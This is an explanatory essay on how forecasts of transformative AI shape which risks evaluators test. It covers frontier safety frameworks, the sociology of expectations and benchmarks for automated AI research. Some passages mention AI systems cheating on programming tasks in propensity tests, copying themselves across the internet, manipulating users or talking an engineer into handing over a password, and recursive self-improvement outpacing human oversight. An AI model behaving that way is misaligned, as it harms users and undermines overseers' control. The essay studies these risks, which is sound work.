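# How expectations about transformative AI shape which risks evaluators choose to test

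## What is an AI evaluation, and what is transformative AI?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects people. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes, non-profits and academics run other evaluations. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, whether a public body should buy it and what the law should require. But a modern chatbot can write code, give medical advice and keep a lonely person company, and nobody can test for everything that might go wrong. Evaluators have to choose which risks to test, and their choice depends partly on what they expect AI to become. Someone who thinks AI will outperform human scientists within two years will probably want different tests from someone who expects useful but unreliable software to spread slowly through offices.

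### Capability, propensity and impact

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester helps it do its best. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, began with a capability test of whether a language model could spread across the internet by earning money, acquiring computing power and using it to run more copies of itself. Henshall (2024) reported in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that METR's researchers looked for the prompts that drew the best performance from the model, gave it tools, and trained it further on component tasks such as searching through a large number of files. If a model falls far short of copying itself even with this help, that model and slightly stronger ones would probably fail after release too. The models of early 2024 failed badly, but Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected to be less sure of such conclusions as models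 improved.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it toward a particular behavior. A tester might set a programming task that a model can finish quickly only by cheating, and count how often it cheats, even though the tester may already know that it can. Such measurements are sensitive to how the test is designed. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference of more than a hundred researchers and officials, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment.

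An impact test measures what happens to the people who use a system or live with its effects. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. The model would get full marks on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and evaluators would find the problem only by watching its users. Some effects appear only after release. Weidinger and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, where reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mostly in young males. By one count they cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

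### Evaluators and their documents

An evaluator is anyone who designs or runs evaluations. An evaluation is first-party when a developer tests its own model and third-party when anyone else tests it. Third-party evaluators can still depend on developers. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR because she thought a neutral outside body should develop these tests, and METR requires its staff to sell any financial interest in the companies whose systems they examine. But METR could test only what those companies let it see, and its policy director, Chris Painter, told Henshall that the work was better understood as a research collaboration than as external oversight.

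A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists the capabilities that concern the developer, a threshold for each, and the safeguards the developer commits to if a model crosses one. Developers use evaluations to measure models against these thresholds. In an example from *The Singapore Consensus*, if tests show that a model could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, the developer may have to treat that as an unacceptable risk and act before release.

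A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the results, the safeguards it added and, often, what outside testers found. Readers will usually learn more about what a company tests from its system cards than from its framework, because the cards cover work already done. But the company writes the cards itself, and readers cannot tell from them which tests it ran and did not report.

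### Why nobody tests everything

Developers build generative AI to be open-ended, which Weidinger and colleagues argue makes it hard even to say what a test should measure. A car has to survive a crash, but the equivalent requirement for a general-purpose chatbot is much less obvious.

Evaluations can also be expensive. Researchers could run older language tests on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, running HELM, a large suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. The fees would have been higher if Anthropic and Microsoft had not let the researchers use their models free of charge. Such an expense is minor for a large developer but significant for a university group.

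Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. METR had 20 employees in March 2024. Barnes told Henshall that METR concentrated on whether models can act autonomously partly because such tests need less specialised expertise than, say, tests for help with biological weapons, and partly because METR was particularly concerned about an AI system that people could not simply turn off. Both convenience and expectations about future AI therefore influenced the choice, though it is hard to say how much each mattered.

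Access and time further limit which risks evaluators can test. In 2024 no company was required to open its models to outside testers, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, pointed out that evaluators who criticised a developer risked losing the access they had. The models also kept changing. "The evals are not ready," Painter said that March, and he doubted they would be ready within a year. Time pressure limits impact tests most, because studying how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a person takes months. An evaluator's evaluation portfolio is the full set of risks it tests and the effort it gives to each.

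### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it in a background post for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. The short definition was AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal to judgement and added a longer version, under which a system qualifies if it meets any one of these descriptions:

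- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

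Transformative AI is different from artificial general intelligence (AGI), although people often use the terms interchangeably. AGI is defined by what a machine can do, usually compared with a human, and transformative AI by how much it changes the world. A system that could only read scientific papers and design experiments would fall far short of AGI, but on Karnofsky's account it might still be transformative. An AGI could also fail to be transformative, for example if it were too expensive for anyone to run.

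People also disagree about how much a machine must do to count as AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale on which "minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

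"Transformative" is also ambiguous. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers used it for anything from business software to the remaking of civilisation, and proposed three levels. The historical cases they draw on differ too much in scope for a single level. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but not most of economic life, electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, and the industrial revolution altered the long-run course of growth and well-being. They argue that no motivated group could practically have reversed any of these changes. The distinction between levels matters for testing because an evaluator who waits for human-level generality could miss a narrow system that does irreversible damage in one domain.

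### How far forecasts diverge

Forecasts of transformative AI from people at Google DeepMind alone cover much of the current range. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Co-founder Shane Legg has put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expects full AGI three to six years after that (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company whose median date for full automation is 2040.

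Legg and Erdil could both be right, since minimal AGI is a much lower bar than full automation. A more direct comparison comes from the same conversation, where Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that they surpass every human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to demand a serious plan.

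Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasts sharply that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Evaluators shape such expectations as well as responding to them, since the group's biggest single reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

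Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that the METR report concerns the automation of AI research and leaves open whether such automation leads to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time think that progress in other fields will stall for lack of data from those fields, which the report does not address. The objection seems right, though it only removes a reason to expect superintelligence soon and gives no reason to expect it late.

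Larger panels give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050; the superforecasters' median year was 2047. The survey used a strict definition of AGI, under which a system had to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be something greater still. They therefore gave a 35% chance of roughly what Karnofsky called transformative AI by 2040, a decade before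 their median date for AGI.

Recent progress partly supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. But a good record of forecasting capabilities a year ahead is weak evidence about when AI will transform society. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI remains a "normal technology" in its effects unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, so evaluators are among those who disagree about the timing.

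### Two complaints about what gets tested

Some critics say evaluators who concentrate on future dangers fail to measure present harms, while others say emerging capabilities go unmeasured when evaluators concentrate on present harms.

The first group usually wants more social-impact evaluations, which cover effects such as bias, loss of privacy and unequal performance for different people. The second wants more dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could carry out a highly damaging act or give someone serious help with one. Social-impact evaluations look at harm to people, while dangerous-capability tests look at what a system can do. Either can lie in the present or the future, so the two are not quite opposite ends of a scale. Mass unemployment, for example, would be a social impact that has yet to arrive, while a model that anyone can use may already be good at finding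 flaws in software.

Manipulation belongs on both lists. Some people already rely on chatbots emotionally in ways that harm them, which Weidinger and colleagues include among the failures of products now in use. A chatbot that exploited this reliance to keep someone talking would be doing harm today. A far more capable system that was just as persuasive might talk an engineer into handing over a password. An evaluator could measure how far a model shifts opinions when told to try, count how often it pressures users without being told to, or follow users for a year to see how it affects them. Weidinger and colleagues divide misinformation in a similar way. A tester can check a model's facts from its output alone, but has to study people to learn whether they believe a falsehood, and wider systems to learn how it spreads. Counting all evaluations of manipulation under one list therefore makes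 the other look more neglected than it is.

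## How can an expected future change what people do now?

Nobody can yet check whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or in 2050, but people already act on their guesses. Investors buy into companies that promise it, governments plan for it, and evaluators decide which tests to build first. The sociology of expectations studies these effects. It defines an expectation as a statement about a future technology that circulates among people and affects what they do now. This definition excludes private hunches, but it covers a forecast that thousands of people repeat and act on, even if the forecast turns out to be badly wrong.

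Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the field's basic shift from looking into the future to looking at it. Researchers who look at the future ask who is making predictions, who hears them, and how people use them to raise money, coordinate their work or cope with uncertainty, rather than when a technology will arrive and what it will do. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, treated expectations as central to how science and technology develop. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Their main idea is that a promising technology attracts money, skilled people and legitimacy, all of which make the promise more likely to come true.

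Studying a forecast's effects requires different evidence from testing its accuracy. A researcher usually has to wait to find out whether the forecast is accurate, but its effects show up much sooner, in budgets, committee membership and what people say in interviews.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, compared a technological promise to an unwritten contract. In a passage that Brown and Michael quote, van Lente credits such promises with the power to "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". The promise–requirement cycle describes how they come to have that power:

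1. Somebody announces that a technology could do something valuable. At this stage it is only an option, and others can ignore it without giving a reason.
2. Enough people accept the promise to put it on an agenda. A ministry mentions it in a plan, or a company's directors ask what their rivals are doing about it.
3. Engineers and officials turn the agenda into specifications, which state what the technology has to do, how well and by when.
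4. Funders pay for projects that work toward the specifications, and for a while they shield those projects from demands for a finished product.
5. The projects produce results, and researchers base new promises on them. Even a failure can help, if researchers can present it as a well-defined problem for the next project to solve.

The important change comes between the first step and the third. Once a promise is on the agenda, anyone who wants to stay out has to explain why. A company may then invest mainly because it expects its rivals to invest, and an industry can commit to a technology that few of its members would have chosen alone. A feared danger can go through the same steps and become a specification for a test.

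Van Lente and Arie Rip traced this process in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (*Social Studies of Science*, 1998). A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to take salt out of seawater, and hospitals use them to clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. These jobs have different customers, and the people who do them need not think of themselves as one field. The umbrella term "membrane technology" grouped the jobs together, so a success in one use could count as a reason to invest in the others.

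The umbrella term led to what van Lente and Rip call mutual positioning. When some people speak of a field as if it exists, others have to decide how they relate to it. A university group can present its work as membrane research and gain a claim on any money set aside for the field. A company that stays away risks seeming to have missed something, and an official may worry that other countries are ahead. In the next stage, agenda building, the participants settle which problems the field has to solve and who will work on them. By the end of this process, the term, which had begun as little more than a way of talking, referred to programmes, budgets and jobs.

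The study covers a single field, and that field succeeded. Because membranes did separate salt from water, we can't tell from this one case how much the field grew because of the promise and how much because the membranes worked.

Speakers can also broaden or narrow an umbrella term to suit their purposes. Rip later noticed that promoters of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, applied the word to a vast range of research when they described its promise. When the conversation turned to risk, they presented the same technologies as much less revolutionary.

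### Pig organs and the certainty trough

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, as an example of a promise that stalled. They gathered documents going back two decades or more, held focus groups with members of the public, and interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and others close to the work. They asked these people what everyone had expected ten years earlier, and whether newer fields such as stem cells would go the same way.

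In the early 1990s researchers hoped that pigs carrying human genes would grow organs that a patient's immune system could tolerate. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The main obstacle they saw was hyperacute rejection, an immune attack that destroys a foreign organ within minutes or hours. A government regulator remembered the belief that once this was overcome "it would all be plain sailing", but a commercial researcher explained that other immune barriers then emerged. Some of the enthusiasm was also commercial, because people with animal organs would need drugs to suppress their immune systems, and one of the larger pharmaceutical companies saw a huge market for these drugs.

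By the time of the interviews, nearly everybody agreed that the early hopes for pig organs had been naive, but they disagreed about stem cells. A researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, the Edinburgh laboratory that cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls" and blamed the pressure to raise money. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation thought stem cells would progress quite quickly because, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a human, they don't go against basic biology.

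The Roslin researcher was telling a familiar story, in which hype surrounds every new technology and disappointment follows. Brown wrote elsewhere that people in the life sciences are "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment". Brown and Michael argue that the story is circular as an explanation, because people judge a technology to be at an early stage partly from the excitement around it, and then use the early stage to explain the excitement. Brown and Michael suggest asking how close each speaker is to the scientific work.

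To explain this, they borrow the certainty trough from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, which relates people's uncertainty to their distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce knowledge, because they have seen how experiments go wrong. It is lower among the people who use that knowledge, who see the finished claim but few of the problems behind it. It is high again among outsiders and competitors, such as an animal-rights campaigner or a company selling a rival treatment, who may doubt the work on moral, economic or political grounds. On this account, the surgeon was hopeful about stem cells because other people were doing the research.

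The trough can also narrow. Kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for xenotransplantation, but the regulator recalled that their expectations fell rapidly once they learned about the hurdles. As the problems became public, fewer people remained certain.

Scientists are often the loudest optimists, which is an obvious difficulty for this account. Brown and Michael answer that a scientist can occupy two roles. In the laboratory, the scientist produces knowledge and is cautious about it. When seeking investment, the same person uses that knowledge to attract money and speaks with a user's certainty. They do not accuse such scientists of lying, and see no necessary contradiction in moving between the roles. But they do see a problem of accountability, because the entrepreneur gains at once from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the consequences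 of a later failure.

The proviso is plausible, but it makes the model very hard to refute. If a confident scientist counts as a user and a cautious one as a producer, the model will fit whatever scientists say. A proper test would assign people to positions before asking how certain they are, or record the same person in both settings. Brown and Michael did neither, and they describe their evidence as a "small fieldwork snapshot". People with something to sell can also have good reason to be confident. In Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, company leaders were more accurate than the public or the superforecasters.

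### Hopes and fears

Feared futures can change what people do now, just as hoped-for ones can. Selin (2006) describes nanotechnology as a field full of promises and of threats such as "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume whatever is around them. Selin treats both as scripts, or stories about what the technology might do. Either kind can give people roles. If engineers might one day build a machine that copies itself, then somebody ought to find out whether it is possible and somebody ought to write rules for it, and a funder who declines to pay for either may have to explain why.

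Hope is sometimes more persuasive than fear. Michael Mulkay studied the British parliamentary debates on embryo research, in which speakers appealed to both. It is hard to oppose a cure in Parliament, and Brown and Michael cite the study for its finding that hopeful pictures of the future were especially hard to attack.

However, hopes and fears probably fade in different ways. Investors who hope for a product can take their money elsewhere if it doesn't eventually appear. People who fund precautions have no similar test, because if the disaster doesn't arrive, they can reasonably say that the precautions worked or that the disaster is still coming. People can therefore keep worrying about a feared future for a long time without new evidence. This is one reason the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to ethicists devoting limited concern to speculative technologies.

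### When an expectation changes the outcome

Sociologists call a statement performative when it helps bring about a state of affairs as well as describing one. This is a much weaker claim than saying that predictions make themselves come true, though people sometimes confuse the two. Suppose an event would happen with probability *p* if nobody spread the expectation that it would happen, and with probability *q* if people did. The expectation is self-fulfilling if *q* is greater than *p*, and self-defeating if *q* is less than *p*. It can be performative even if *p* and *q* are equal, because people may build laboratories and change careers in response without making the event any more or less likely.

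The hopes for pig organs were performative at least in this weaker sense. They brought in a drug company's money and the support of patients' groups, but the trials still did not begin on schedule. Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling expectation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, and chip companies came to plan their research around that rate. Each supplier had to keep up because it expected the others to. But planning could not have kept the doubling going if smaller transistors had stopped working.

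Warnings are often meant to prevent what they predict. In the late 1990s, many programmers feared that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been exaggerated and pointed to countries that had spent far less and also had few failures. The small number of failures was consistent with both views. Comparing countries was more informative because it gave at least a rough idea of what would have happened without the repairs.

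Scepticism has effects too. Brown and Michael say that by predicting trouble for stem cells, the Roslin researcher made it harder for the field's promoters to win allies, while the surgeon's optimism helped them. This is reasonable in principle, but a remark to a visiting sociologist seems unlikely to have led a funder to reject a grant. Showing an effect would require evidence that this remark, or others like it, influenced an actual decision.

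### What sociologists make of AGI

Three recent papers apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two of them use the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed to compare how different countries picture their future with technology. They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". An imaginary is the wider picture of a good society that gives people a reason to care about an expectation, which can be a single claim such as a date for AGI.

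In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) asks whether companies now produce imaginaries as states do. Barkett analyzes two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The study uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text includes, what it leaves out, and what position its writer speaks from.

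Barkett finds the same four moves in Altman's and Amodei's essays. Each writer rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticises leaders who talk like a prophet bringing people to salvation, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both writers present AGI as the next step in human progress, as when Altman sums up years of contested research and investment as "deep learning worked". Both acknowledge risks but make them part of an optimistic story. Both also imply that their own companies are indispensable to reaching the future they describe. Since the two men are competitors with very different styles, Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from their companies' position.

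Two essays are not enough to establish this. The writers may share a genre, or they may simply believe the same things about AI. Comparing their essays with ones by the heads of fusion or biotechnology companies would help to separate these explanations. The evidence for the first move is also uneven, because in his supposed disclaimer Altman does little more than admit that the challenges are serious. Amodei's essay provides more persuasive evidence, because Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says outright that he chose which future to talk about partly for the effect it would have. He wrote that he and the company had mostly talked about risks instead of benefits in order to "maximize leverage".

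Non-profits and investors, as well as companies, have visions of the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments intervene, represents concern about existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants communities to have a say in technology and the right to refuse it, represents critical AI scholarship. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future it describes, whose interests and values it favours, what part science plays, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

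They conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This seems wrong, at least for DAIR. Warning that something bad will happen unless people act assumes that people can choose to act, and by this standard telling a friend to see a doctor would count as determinism. The comparison is more useful for showing how directly each camp's picture of the future leads to what it wants done. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants regulators out of the way, and DAIR wants researchers to involve the communities they study from the start and to pay them.

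Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for these pictures of the future in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They read this as a sign that officials equated more computing power with more danger. That is plausible, but officials may also have chosen computing power because it is easy to count. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved.

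Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and collapses if the product disappoints. Deep hype rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that it has failed. On this account, vagueness is an advantage because people can all invest in AGI without agreeing on what it is, what it will be for, when it will arrive or how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves lists these four uncertainties and five more about AGI's consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival. Promoters can exaggerate the dangers as well as the benefits, since both make the technology seem important and its builders seem necessary.

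The paper is theoretical and draws on "a series of statements and documents" from prominent people in AI. Belsunces Gonçalves does not say how many there were or how they were chosen, so readers cannot tell whether other statements would have counted against the theory. The paper's best evidence that expectations attract resources is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which had AGI research as a stated purpose. But ChatGPT was already very popular by then, and some investors may have cared more about it than about AGI.

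Some of the promises about AGI can be checked, which weakens the claim that nobody can check them. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but one of the forecasts in the paper has hardly moved. In 2011, Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and the recent forecast of "minimal AGI" keeps the same odds and year. Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and has said roughly what would count as one. These forecasts may be wrong, but it will be fairly easy to find out. The description fits undated promises of abundance for all much better.

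### Does talk about AGI draw attention away from other risks?

Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI hype "redirects attention and resources" and displaces nearer concerns such as algorithmic bias, environmental damage and job losses. Such displacement would matter a great deal for testing, but the paper's documents only show what people in the industry say. To find out whether this talk displaced anything, a researcher would need to know what evaluators tested before it began, what they tested afterwards, and what they would have tested without it. None of the three papers has such data. Barkett says that discourse analysis cannot establish how audiences receive a text, let alone what they do next.

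*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories of AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about present problems, and found that they do not. Participants consistently gave more weight to bias, misinformation and job losses than to catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically becoming less alert to current ones.

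*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that gives the sample size as 10,800, rejects the distraction claim as untrue because of this result. The result counts heavily against the claim as a statement about public opinion, but it is much weaker evidence about evaluators. Worrying about a second danger takes a survey participant almost no effort, whereas an evaluator as small as METR has few staff, and the hours they spend on self-copying models leave fewer for other work. New fears might also bring in money for more testing of every kind. The survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

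The transplant study contains a small example of useful evidence, because it connects an expectation to a decision about oversight, which reading a manifesto cannot do. The regulator told Brown and Michael that the committee overseeing xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everyone expected the field to be about whole organs. Yet researchers were also interested in putting animal cells into the nervous system. The expectation had apparently determined which experts were on the committee, and so perhaps which risks it was well equipped to notice. This is one person's recollection, and nobody has shown that the committee missed anything.

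### Influential expectations can be true

Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The paper cites researchers who hold that view and others who think current systems already amount to AGI, but its own analysis does not help to decide between them. Everything it describes, including the enormous investments, the loose definitions and the sense of urgency, could occur whether AGI was impossible or three years away. In the second case, investors would have even better reason to hurry.

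Hype would be evidence against a technology if it were more common around failures than around successes. That may be so, and Brown and Michael remark that "the past is littered with failed futures". But people also promised a great deal for electricity and the internet, and none of the three papers on AGI counts the cases on each side. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could soon help someone build a weapon will learn little from studying who benefits from saying so. Motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but the evaluator has to check it by looking at what the models can do.

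Brown and Michael are more careful to keep representations of the future separate from what actually happens, and they add that their own model is subject to the processes it describes. Disappointment calls for the same caution, because it is also an expectation and can deprive a field of funding. The Roslin researcher thought the first phase of xenotransplantation was fading out and wondered whether there would be a second, adding "who knows". In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a dying man the heart of a gene-edited pig, and he lived for two months. The company that had planned trials for 1996 was badly wrong about the date, but surgeons did eventually try a pig's organ in a patient, as it had expected.

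## How does an expected danger become a test?

An expected danger becomes a test through a series of choices, each of which makes it narrower and easier to measure. People first describe a future they fear. Someone then writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause the harm. From the threat model, evaluators work out which capability the system would need, and a developer sets a threshold for how much of that capability is too much. Evaluators then devise a task they can score, run a model on it and report the result, which can change what people expect next. The sequence resembles the promise–requirement cycle, with a test in place of the funded project.

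### Automated AI research, from the worry to the score

AI that does AI research is a good example because people have worried about it for about sixty years and developers now publish scores for it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI included a similar idea, a system that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, but an evaluator could not have built a test from either description.

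The threat model adds the missing steps. A model becomes good enough to do the work of a company's researchers. The company runs thousands of copies, which build a better model, which helps to build the one after that. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Capabilities then rise faster than people can test for dangers, protect the models from thieves or check that they still follow instructions. Automated research is an unusual danger because the harm would be indirect, coming later from a weapon or a system that people could not control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

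In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few existing tests looked for harms that large. The paper's 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits. They supported the proposal by citing what AI researchers expected. In a 2022 survey, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities included cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and "AI development", which a model would have if, for example, it could build new AI systems from scratch or make the people who build dangerous ones much more productive.

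The paper deliberately left out two kinds of risk. Structural risks depend heavily on how a system interacts with society, so testing the model alone reveals less about them. It left risks from incompetence, where a model does an important job badly, to existing tests. That was a sensible limit for a paper about new tests, but the companies' later lists of dangers had roughly the same scope.

Developers then began setting thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky called such policies "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have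 to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of developers until a model triggers it. But which dangers they think deserve a commitment still depends on what they expect.

For automated research, the three companies set different thresholds:

- OpenAI's "high" threshold, from April 2025, is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "critical" threshold includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.
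- Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.
- Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and a higher one for fitting two years of progress into one.

Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines raw computing with gains from better methods, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate, or roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35), would cross the higher threshold if it happened within a single year.

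Evaluators don't want to wait a year to find out whether AI can automate research, so they give models small pieces of it. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for each task, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. An evaluator who had used only the two-hour version would have formed a very different view of how close automated research was. OpenAI has tested models on 20 problems from its own work, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

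In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic judged that a fourfold speed-up would take an expert four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than sixteenfold that November. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 could not replace an entry-level researcher, partly because none of 18 employees who used it heavily thought it could.

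Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators choose tasks a model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous thing. Failure is therefore reassuring, while success removes that reassurance without proving that the model is dangerous. The developer then needs other evidence, so Anthropic was not changing its standard by looking for more. However, an opinion poll of 18 employees is rather weak evidence for a decision this important.

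Testing for future models requires further assumptions. Developers look for a precursor, a lesser capability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that nobody can currently show that the precursor must come first, or that the gap between the two will be long enough to notice. For example, a single new model might become capable of both day-long and month-long research projects. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a company cannot justify such assumptions. Readers can accept their criticism even if they find that remedy too strict.

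By 2026 Anthropic was also looking for signs that its models' overall progress was accelerating. It fitted a straight line through its best models' scores on a combined index of capabilities and checked whether new models scored above it. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the margin of error, but Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. The index alone can't show whether AI or Anthropic's human researchers produced the jump.

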